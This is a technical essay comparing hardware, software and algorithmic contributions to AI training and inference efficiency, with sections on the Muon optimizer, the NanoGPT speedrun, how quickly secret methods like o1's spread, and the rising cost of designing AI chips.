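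The H100 speed used in this comparison, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, is too high. A footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet (2023) says that this figure is "With sparsity," a feature that doubles the peak speed but that ordinary training can't use. NVIDIA (2022) listed preliminary speeds of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity and 2,000 trillion with it, and Lockwood gives the final speed without it as 989.4 trillion. With that speed, the hardware factor falls to 5.5 and the software factor roughly doubles.

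The lower figure also fits better with the long-run growth in 16-bit speed per dollar for NVIDIA's data center GPUs, which is a factor of 1.41 a year. Growing at that rate for five years gives a factor of 5.5. A factor of 11 would require growth of 1.6 times a year.

The algorithm factor is less certain, because OpenAI did not publish how many times GPT-2 XL went through its training data. The dataset had roughly 10 billion tokens. Gundlach assumes ten passes, or 100 billion tokens, compared with about 30 billion for Karpathy's version. Gundlach also quotes an Epoch AI database entry that lists claims of 12, 20 and 100 passes and uses 20. The table shows how a total gain of 64 splits if we assume 10 or 20 passes.

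| H100 speed | Passes through the data in 2019 | Hardware factor | Algorithm factor | Software factor (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sparsity | 10 | 11 | 3 | 1.9 |
| With sparsity | 20 | 11 | 6 | Just under 1 |
| Without sparsity | 10 | 5.5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Without sparsity | 20 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.9 |

Gundlach rejected 20 passes because they implied that software had become less efficient since 2019. With the corrected H100 speed, that objection disappears.

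Twenty passes may be the better assumption. Training a model of this size takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so ten passes come to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. At peak speed, 32 TPU v3s could do nine times as much in a week, so OpenAI would have reached only 11% utilization with ten passes and 22% with twenty. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists utilization for five training efforts from 2019 to 2025, all between 30% and 55%. OpenAI may have done worse than the others, but 22% is easier to believe than 11%.

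Hardware leads in Gundlach's version of the example, and still leads after the correction if OpenAI made 10 passes. If it made 20, algorithms are slightly ahead. Gundlach thinks the prices and pass counts could easily be off by a factor of four, so we can't tell from the evidence which result is right.

Gundlach attributes the algorithm factor here to FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and to fewer passes through the same text, so this factor too has little to do with architecture. It may be partly an artifact of the test. Karpathy matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage, and FineWeb-Edu may suit that test well.

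### The next ninefold drop

*Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a further reduction with nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. A model trained with nanochat for 3.04 hours on eight H100s, at a cost of $73, beat GPT-2 XL's average score on 22 benchmarks.

This drop is easier to split because the chip is the same as in 2024. A run log in the nanochat documentation on Mintlify lists 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, which implies 50% utilization. The 2024 run used roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP at about 44% utilization. The rental price of an H100 fell from $3.50 to $3 an hour.

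| Factor | 2019 to 2024, with ten passes | July 2024 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Software | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Algorithms and data | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 64 | 9 |

The factor of 7 is approximate because Karpathy used different tests in the two years. Still, cheaper rent and higher utilization could each explain at most a small part of a ninefold drop. Karpathy credits many of the changes to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. They include a new optimizer called Muon and extra tables of weights that the model can look up with almost no calculation.

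*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly splits the 600-fold gain since 2019 into four factors: about 6 from hardware, 2.5 from optimizing the software, 5 from learning algorithms and 8 from data. If OpenAI made 20 passes, the FLOP counts support the first two guesses, giving 6.3 for hardware and 2.3 for software. The remaining factor of 42 comes from using fewer operations, and is close to the 40 that the guesses for algorithms and data multiply to. But the FLOP counts can't show how to divide the 42 between algorithms and data. That would take experiments that change one and keep the other fixed.

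### A contest that fixes the chips and the data

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to such an experiment. Contestants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on text from the FineWeb dataset, using eight H100s. The model has about 124 million weights, like the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

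Gundlach used AI tools to estimate how many FLOP each record run in the contest needed. Almost all of the speedup came from reducing that number. Everything else, including faster kernels and shorter number formats, sped up the runs by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest.

Gundlach spreads the contest's 31-fold speedup over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, and so puts algorithmic progress at a factor of 1.61 a year. The contest achieved that speedup in less than two years, and spreading it over that time gives a factor of about 6.5 a year.

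Both rates are correct, but the higher one mostly shows how fast people can adopt existing ideas, while the lower rate, 1.61, is a better estimate of how fast the field produces them. The starting program used a training recipe much like GPT-2's from 2019, so contestants could begin by adding ideas that others had published since. METR found that imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest 1.6.

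The later records support the lower rate. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and then hardly changed until July. The drop from 3 minutes to 81.2 seconds is a 2.2-fold speedup in 16 months, or about 1.8-fold a year. Progress also took more effort by then. Djdumpling and two classmates ran dozens of failed experiments before finding a change that saved 0.6 seconds.

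Gundlach found a similar rate, 1.58 a year at about 10^18 FLOP, by interpolating earlier experiments run with colleagues. The two sources agree less than these rates suggest. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77. Some speedrun tricks probably work only for this model and this contest. The contest also doesn't measure gains from better data or, because it keeps the model small, gains that depend on scale.

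### Why the starting point changes the software share

Software contributed little to the speedrun because the starting program was already fast. Karpathy had built it in 2024 with FlashAttention, a compiler and kernels that combined several operations. A program that starts at 5% utilization has much more to gain from better software.

Some individual software changes had much larger effects than the overall factor of 1.1. Switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing attention kernels, made training 30% faster, according to METR. A newer version of PyTorch added 9%. The total is still small, probably for two reasons. FlexAttention lets a model skip part of the attention calculation, and the split counts this as a reduction in FLOP. Other changes may also have lowered utilization, in which case some of the software gains only offset that loss.

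A less efficient starting point gives a very different split. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2. Whitfill and Gundlach agree that the FLOP required fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. That leaves a factor of roughly 17 to 26 for everything else, including FlashAttention and 16-bit numbers.

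The number format alone could explain much of this. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 67 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed on tensor cores. A program that started with 32-bit arithmetic could run much faster by switching to 16-bit, but the gain would also depend on the chip having tensor cores. Multiplying Whitfill's 707 by the growth in peak 16-bit speed per dollar would probably count part of that gain twice.

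### What lower prices for running models show

Researchers can estimate the number of operations used to train a model, but companies that sell access to models usually publish only the price of using them. *The Price of Progress* tries to infer algorithmic progress from those prices.

The study multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, from April 2024 to November 2025. It then fitted

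ln(price) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

so that the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. They cover GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Annual price reduction (90% interval) | GPQA-Diamond | Mock AIME |
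|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Open-weight models, after removing hardware | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the price of a given score fell by an estimated factor of 4.7, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices may not have fallen at all.

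The study removes the effect of competition by using only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same model, so none should be able to charge much more than it costs to run. The approach is reasonable, but the size of the effect varies suspiciously between tests. Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight ones gives 1.15 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on the mathematics test. Lower profit margins should reduce prices by about the same factor whatever a customer asks. The larger gap in mathematics could reflect faster technical progress in closed models, in which case excluding those models also removes some real progress from the estimate.

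To remove the effect of hardware improvements, the study divides by about 1.43, a number it gets by treating an Epoch AI estimate as a 30% annual fall in cost. But according to the title of the source, performance per dollar rises 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the estimate for algorithms to about 3.5.

The choice of hardware measure could matter more than this error. Price-performance roughly doubled in the year after mid-2024 as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, and dividing by 2 would leave a gain of about 2.3 times for algorithms. But generating text often depends on memory bandwidth. Bandwidth per dollar has grown by a factor of only 1.08 a year, and dividing by that would leave 4.3 times. Considering the hardware adjustment alone, a range of 2.3 to 4.3 times for algorithms seems fair, but the statistical intervals are wider.

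The remainder is broader than "algorithms" suggests, because it includes faster kernels and better ways of sharing a chip among users, which both belong to the software layer. It also includes distillation from larger models, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues is the main reason prices have fallen. If that is right, the decline depends partly on companies continuing to train larger models and would slow if they stopped.

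*The Price of Progress* supports its estimate by citing a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 on the same hardware. But that is only about 1.8-fold a year.

The results also vary widely with the choice of models and scores. For all open-weight models, including those that were never the best value, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone would explain. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Dividing 1.7 by the study's hardware factor leaves 1.2 for everything else, so hardware contributed more than all other causes combined in the lowest range.

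### Older comparisons

People were comparing hardware and algorithms long before language models. The best-known example comes from a report by White House advisers, quoted on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Over 15 years, computers became 43 million times as fast at solving a production-planning problem. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

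Hardware improved by a factor of 1.6 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.0, so the gap is smaller than it looks. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the gain. The example also covers only one problem, and people tend to repeat the most striking cases.

In her 2013 report on algorithmic progress in six domains, Katja Grace attributed about half of the progress in chess and Go programs and in several physics simulations to hardware, according to passages that Hanson quoted before the report came out. She noted that the chess estimates were very noisy and that the simulations were chosen because software had improved them. For image recognition, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 44-fold reduction from 2012 to 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 model. That is a factor of 1.7 a year, somewhat faster than long-run growth in hardware price-performance.

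Hanson asked why the two rates should be similar at all. Large companies develop hardware through closely coordinated projects, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy from one another. Hanson considered several possible common causes:

- Both are digital technologies, which lend themselves to formal reasoning.
- Better software tools help both kinds of engineer.
- Better algorithms make each new generation of hardware possible.
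- Better hardware lets researchers try more algorithms.

Hanson found the last explanation the most plausible and later added a variant, in which people already know better algorithms but need larger computers to benefit from them. The scale-dependent gains in language models fit the variant well. Both versions imply that algorithmic progress will slow if hardware progress does. The speedrun is a partial counterexample, since contestants kept finding improvements on the same eight chips, though much more slowly after the first few months.

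### When each layer leads

Factors in the table are annual unless otherwise noted. Where a study has no hardware figure, the hardware column uses 1.41, the long-run growth in 16-bit speed per dollar. A dash means the source has no separate estimate.

| Comparison | Hardware | Software | Algorithms and data | When the ranking holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching GPT-2 XL, 2019–2024 | 1.41 | 1.1–1.3 | 1.2–1.4 | Hardware leads if OpenAI made ten passes through its data; with 20 it is nearly level with algorithms |
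| Cost of matching GPT-2 XL, 2024–2026 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.6 | Algorithms lead while the chip stays the same and there are known ideas to adopt |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Fixed | 1.1 over the whole contest | 1.6 | Algorithms lead when the software is already fast |
| NVIDIA's GB300 running the same models | Fixed | 1.2–2.8 in about six months | Fixed | Software leads on a new chip, until it nears the chip's limits |
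| Very small language models, 2012–2023 | 1.41 | – | 1.3–1.5 | Neither has a clear lead |
| Language models of all sizes, 2012–2023 | 1.41 | – | 2.8 | Algorithms lead if training compute keeps growing |
| Price of a given benchmark score, 2024–2025 | 1.1–2 | Included with algorithms | 2.3–4.3 | Algorithms and software lead among the best-value models; hardware leads for the easiest scores |
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.41 | – | 1.7 | Algorithms lead at this one level of accuracy |
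| Production planning, over 15 years | 1.6 | – | 2.0 | Algorithms lead on this one problem |

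## What open publication does for algorithmic progress

Open publication probably speeds up algorithmic progress, because other researchers can test a published idea within days and build on it within months. Nine months after the Muon optimizer set a record in an open contest, it had been used to train a model with a trillion weights. But keeping a method secret seems to hold back capable rivals for only a few months. Nobody seems to have measured how much more slowly algorithms would improve if AI companies published nothing.

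### How one published result speeds up the next

Without publication, laboratories repeat one another's work. If ten laboratories would each spend $1 million to find out that a method works, publishing the first result frees up to $9 million for other experiments. The potential savings are large because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The actual savings are smaller because each laboratory still has to check that a published method works on its own models, and because researchers seldom publish their failures, so others repeat them.

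Publication also lets outsiders check claims. Developers of new optimizers have often said that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers on models with up to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one carefully. At the largest size, the best optimizer was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Comparing optimizers partway through training can mislead, because their ranking can change before the end.

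Shared code means that trying a new algorithm takes less work. Muon is harder than AdamW to run on many chips because it needs whole matrices, while AdamW can work on pieces of them. NVIDIA has added Muon to Megatron, a public library for large training runs. In a test on 256 GB300 GPUs using the design of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, each GPU did 1,051 trillion FLOP/s of work on the model with AdamW and 1,029 trillion with Muon, so training steps took about 2% longer with Muon. A laboratory that uses Megatron can run Muon this efficiently without writing the code itself.

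Finally, researchers can combine ideas from different places. The NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough measure of how much this helps. METR's split of the speedup implies that 86% of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from ideas that contestants imported or adapted from elsewhere. That share is probably higher than in ordinary research, because the contest started from an old training recipe.

### What the publisher gives up

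A company that keeps a better method to itself has a lead over its rivals. In terms of the field's normal progress, the lead is worth

lead in years = ln(compute-equivalent gain) ÷ ln(annual factor of algorithmic progress)

A method that halves the compute needed for training puts its developer about 3.6 months ahead if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and about 8 months ahead if they improve 2.8-fold. The lead lasts until rivals discover or copy the method. Publishing it ends the lead almost at once and saves rivals the cost of the research.

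Copying a published method still takes work. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI have much less compute than the leaders but use far more of it for experiments than for final training runs. A laboratory can know that a method exists without knowing which settings to use or what will break at scale.

Publication can also help a rival with more compute more than it helps the publisher. If a method's gain grows with compute, the company with the largest training runs benefits most. With the Transformer, for example, a rival with ten times the compute would have gained about 2.4 times as much. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying does much to close the gap between small and large laboratories, since the large ones read the same papers.

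### Muon, from a speedrun to a trillion weights

When AdamW adjusts the weights, it handles them as one long list, as Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) explains. But most of a model's weights belong to matrices, and Muon works on each matrix as a whole. It starts with a running average of recent gradients, a matrix M that one can write as

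M = U × S × Vᵀ

U and V contain directions in which the matrix could change, and S contains the strength of the update in each direction. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so the update is approximately U × Vᵀ and the weaker directions contribute about as much as the stronger ones.

Calculating U and V exactly would be slow on a GPU. Muon instead scales M so that no strength exceeds 1 and repeats the following step five times:

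X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. This needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. Each strength s becomes as + bs³ + cs⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. That is accurate enough for training.

In October 2024, Keller Jordan introduced Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, where training was 35% faster with it than with AdamW, according to PyTorch. The contest was a good test because Muon takes longer per step, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could have set a new record by switching back. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all with Muon. Other people improved it quickly. Vlado Boza found that it works better when applied separately to attention's query, key and value matrices, and Yuchen Jin tested it on larger models and paid for most of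 the computing. A model with 1.5 billion weights matched GPT-2 XL after 10 hours of training with Muon on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW.

It was still unclear whether Muon would work for much larger models or on large clusters. In February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI took up both questions in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that the original version lost its advantage as models and datasets grew, and traced this to two problems.

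The first was that some weights kept growing during long runs. Liu and colleagues fixed this by shrinking all weights slightly at every step, a standard technique called weight decay that the original version had left out. The second was that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to a weight was proportional to

1 ÷ √max(A, B)

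The Muon optimizer made smaller changes to the weights of larger matrices, so a matrix 16 times as wide and tall got changes a quarter as large. This problem would hardly show up in a speedrun, which uses a single small model. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), where A and B are the matrix's dimensions. This made the changes about as large as AdamW's, so laboratories could reuse the learning rates they had already found for AdamW.

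With these corrections, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. Moonshot used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot released the model, checkpoints saved during training, and the code for running Muon on many chips.

By April 2025, outsiders could examine that code. *Dion* (2025) estimated how much computation Muon would add to a training run the size of Llama 3 405B's. In theory, it would add only 0.5% more arithmetic, provided no chip repeated another's work. Moonshot's program did repeat work, and avoiding this would have meant sending more data between chips. *Dion* proposed a related optimizer designed for large clusters.

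**July 2025.** The *Kimi K2* (2025) report describes Moonshot's model with 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, on the order of a million times as much as a speedrun. An earlier trial with 53 billion weights had run into a new problem, as the largest attention scores soon passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. A common remedy, rescaling queries and keys, didn't fit the attention design that Moonshot had taken from DeepSeek-V3, because that design never stores the keys in full when the model is in use.

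Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head after every update. If S is above 100, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, this halves both sets of weights and brings the score down to 100. The training run finished without any sudden jumps in loss, and Moonshot published the method along with the model's weights.

Other laboratories have since used Muon, including Zhipu AI for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-weight GLM-5, and DeepSeek for a model released in 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot have therefore each used a method that the other developed or improved in public. The mathematicians Noah Amsel, David Persson and Robert Gower developed Polar Express, an algorithm that replaces the fixed values of a, b and c with values that are optimal for each step. Persson, whose background is in classical numerical analysis,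 told the Simons Foundation that he hadn't realized he could contribute to machine learning until Gower brought him the problem.

It is clearer that Muon works than how much it saves. Ma found that the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Both figures are well below the 1.9 that Liu and colleagues reported. Kimi K2 doesn't settle the question, because Moonshot didn't train a second version with AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested both optimizers on models with up to 72 billion weights and runs of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon did as well as AdamW or better at the normal batch size, and its lead grew with larger batches, which use more text per step. Larger batches let a laboratory use more chips at once, so some of the benefit may be shorter training runs rather than fewer FLOP.

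Muon went from the speedrun to Kimi K2 in nine months, while designing a large AI chip takes three to four years. Moonshot might have found Muon anyway, since researchers had published similar optimizers for years. But it was able to start from a method already tested in a dozen contest records and spend its effort on the problems that appear only in large models.

### Papers on algorithms and papers on hardware

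Hooker observed in 2020 that the number of machine learning papers had grown exponentially for 30 years, while that of hardware papers had stayed fairly steady. The number of machine learning papers has kept growing. The NeurIPS conference had 90 papers in 1987. NeurIPS (2025) counted 5,290 accepted papers from 21,575 submissions, and Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, give 7,896 for this year's main track.

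Hardware research, previously steady, is now growing too. Submissions to the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), a leading hardware conference, rose by 49% this year, according to Computer Architecture Today. The earlier figures in the table come from MyHuiban, a website that lists conferences. The 2025 ISCA figures are calculated from this year's growth and last year's acceptance rate.

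| | Earlier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, accepted | 90 (1987) | 5,290 | 7,896 |
| ISCA, submitted | 194 (2005) | About 570 | 850 |
| ISCA, accepted | 45 (2005) | About 130 | 161 |

NeurIPS's accepted papers also rose by 49% this year, so the two fields recently grew at a similar pace. Over the longer run, ISCA's submissions grew by about 7% a year and NeurIPS's accepted papers by about 12%. Each figure covers only one conference, and part of the latest jump may come from AI tools that make papers quicker to write.

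The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much researchers can use. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician who is joining the Flatiron Institute, described the many optimizers meant to replace Adam as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses." How easily a reader can try out a result probably matters more. Anyone with a suitable GPU can run a published optimizer the same day. At ISCA, teams submitted code or other materials for 49 papers, and reviewers reproduced the results of 42. But the organizers warned that reviewers don't always have access to the hardware and software that a paper used. Chip companies also keep much of their best work secret.

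### The leading companies now publish less

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started holding back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategically important.

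This is still roughly the pattern in late 2026. For example, *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report from October, cites technical reports for three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 it cites a system card, which mainly covers a model's abilities and safety tests, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 it cites the announcement. One reference list is weak evidence of company policy, but it reflects what another developer could find to cite.

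Chinese companies have a commercial reason to be open. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter's figures can be misleading, because most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through it.

Even open releases are incomplete. The European Open Source AI Index notes that Moonshot published the code for Kimi K2's optimizer but not for the whole training process. Data is usually the largest omission. If better data produced many of the recent gains, publishing an architecture and an optimizer gives rivals only part of what they need.

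Companies also change their minds about openness. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving toward closed models. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. A forecast that assumes Chinese companies will keep publishing therefore depends on a few business decisions.

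### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a useful test of how long a secret method stays exclusive. OpenAI released a preview of it on September 12, 2024. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to teach o1 to reason at length, and that results improved with more training and longer reasoning. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

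DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, 2024, 69 days after o1's release. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, with weights and a detailed report, and R1 was about as good as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI therefore had the method to itself for at most 130 days after releasing o1, though its total lead was longer because it must have had the method for a while before then.

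There are at least three ways DeepSeek could have caught up.

- **Independent work.** DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1. It also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.
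- **Distillation.** OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. DeepSeek told reviewers at the journal Nature that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though web pages in its base model's training data could have included some OpenAI output.
- **Staff movement.** There is no public evidence that anyone took the method from OpenAI to DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which makes this route less likely.

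DeepSeek seems to have caught up with o1 mainly through independent work, helped by what OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI had shown that long reasoning worked and that reinforcement learning could produce it, so DeepSeek knew where to spend its compute. Distillation may have helped the base model, but copying o1's reasoning directly would have been hard because OpenAI hid the full reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is 4 × 10^25, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If both figures are right, DeepSeek caught up with about a tenth of the compute.

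R1's release then made reasoning ability much easier to spread, because a laboratory no longer had to rediscover the method to build a good reasoning model. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's output. The one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that this required around 4 billion tokens of text, a tiny fraction of what training a model from scratch requires.

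Other cases give similar intervals. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months with limited public information. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by around three months in October 2025, and a later Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at four months from January to May 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, opening when a leading laboratory makes an advance and closing as others work out how. If so, an average lag understates the lead just after a breakthrough.

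These intervals probably also understate how long secrets generally last, because people can only count the secrets that got out. A better data-filtering method that a company had kept secret since 2023, for example, wouldn't appear in any list of cases. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, which suggests that some knowledge stays inside companies, although small developers could also be inefficient for other reasons.

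### Would algorithms improve more slowly without publication?

The best evidence on disclosure comes from other fields. In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams examined human genes that the company Celera sequenced first and protected with intellectual property until a public project sequenced them too. This protection reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20–30%. The study measures the effect of restricting use rather than secrecy, because scientists could see Celera's data under certain conditions.

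In a 2021 study, Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger came closer to isolating the effect of access to information. They looked at American libraries that began to offer copies of patents between 1975 and 1997. The patents had the same legal force everywhere, but people near these libraries could now read them more easily. Local patenting rose by 8–20% compared with similar regions. AI researchers might gain more than this from openness, because they can download working code as well as a description, or less, because they have other ways to learn about a rival's methods.

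An obvious objection to the claim that publication matters for AI is that algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed since the leading companies became much more secretive in 2023. Epoch AI's best guess for the recent rate is tenfold a year, compared with 2.8-fold a year for 2012 to 2023.

This is evidence against any claim that progress depends completely on publication, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If secrecy cut the rate by a quarter on a logarithmic scale, roughly in line with Williams' result, a tenfold yearly improvement would become 5.6-fold (10^0.75). Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 is too wide to distinguish between the two. Spending on compute and staff also grew quickly after 2023, which could have hidden a slowdown. And secrecy was only partial, since Chinese companies kept publishing and people could still train models on the output of closed ones.

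The largest gains give a better reason to think publication matters. Two changes account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and both reached other laboratories through publication. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. Other laboratories could have found the Chinchilla rule themselves, but each would have had to pay for the experiments. Publication had also helped spread the mistake that the Chinchilla rule corrected, since the Kaplan rule came from an OpenAI paper that many laboratories trusted.

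## Why hardware changes more slowly than software

Unlike a new training method, an advanced chip takes years to reach its first test and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so chip companies run few experiments and mostly pursue ideas they expect to stay useful. Growth in AI spending lets companies fund more and larger chip projects, but there is little sign that it has made each chip much quicker to develop.

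### Hooker's argument

*The Hardware Lottery*, by Hooker, uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her explanation was largely economic. In 2020 a next-generation chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. Leaked designs could ruin a company, so hardware engineers shared little. Machine learning researchers had no way to influence the chips they would get, and came to treat hardware as "a sunk cost to work around."

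Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, had also discouraged experiments with specialized chips for decades. A company that designed one could find that the next ordinary processor was just as fast. When those regular gains faded, companies turned to chips built around matrix multiplication. Hooker worried that such chips make it more expensive to pursue ideas that need a different kind of hardware.

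### What a chip costs now

The most advanced chips now come from processes called 3 nm and 2 nm (nanometers). These names no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process. Each design needs its own set of masks, which probably costs about $30–40 million for either process. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) put the cost of a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90 nm to 45 nm, more than $10 million for 7 nm and around $40 million for 3 nm. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimated more than $30 million for 2 nm.

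Estimates of the total cost vary much more. The best-known comes from the consulting firm International Business Strategies, which put a large 2 nm chip at $725 million. Shilov points out in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that this assumes a company develops everything from scratch, while real companies reuse or license much of a design. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* suggests that the figure probably covers several related chips. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Apple Spent $1 Billion to Tape Out New M3 Processors* estimated close to $1 billion for Apple's three M3 processors, or about $330 million each. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's first chip could have cost more than $500 million to design.

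| What the estimate covers | Process | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical next-generation chip, as of 2020 (Hooker) | Not given | $30–80 million |
| Start-ups' chips, including software (SemiAnalysis) | 7 nm | $50–75 million |
| One of Apple's three M3 chips, on average | 3 nm | About $330 million |
| New leading-edge chip (Krishna and colleagues) | Not given | Over $400 million |
| OpenAI's first chip | 3 nm | Over $500 million |
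| Large chip developed from scratch (IBS) | 2 nm | $725 million |

None of these figures comes from a company's accounts. Krishna and colleagues work for Verkor, which develops AI agents for chip design and so has a reason to emphasize the cost of conventional design. In 2022, SemiAnalysis thought the widely quoted estimates were far too high. Still, $400 million is a reasonable rough figure for a large AI chip at 3 nm or 2 nm, five times the top of Hooker's range. A modest chip on an older process can still fall within her range.

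### When a trial is worth its cost

A simple rule shows why cost matters so much. A trial is worth running if

chance of success × payoff > cost of the trial

so the lowest acceptable chance of success is the cost divided by the payoff.

Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 XL in 2024 with a training run that cost $672. Hooker's $80 million chip costs as much as about 119,000 such runs. If success were worth $1 billion in either case, the chip would need at least an 8% chance of success to justify its cost, while the run would need only about 1 in 1.5 million. A chip company therefore can't try ideas that will almost certainly fail, as a researcher can with training runs.

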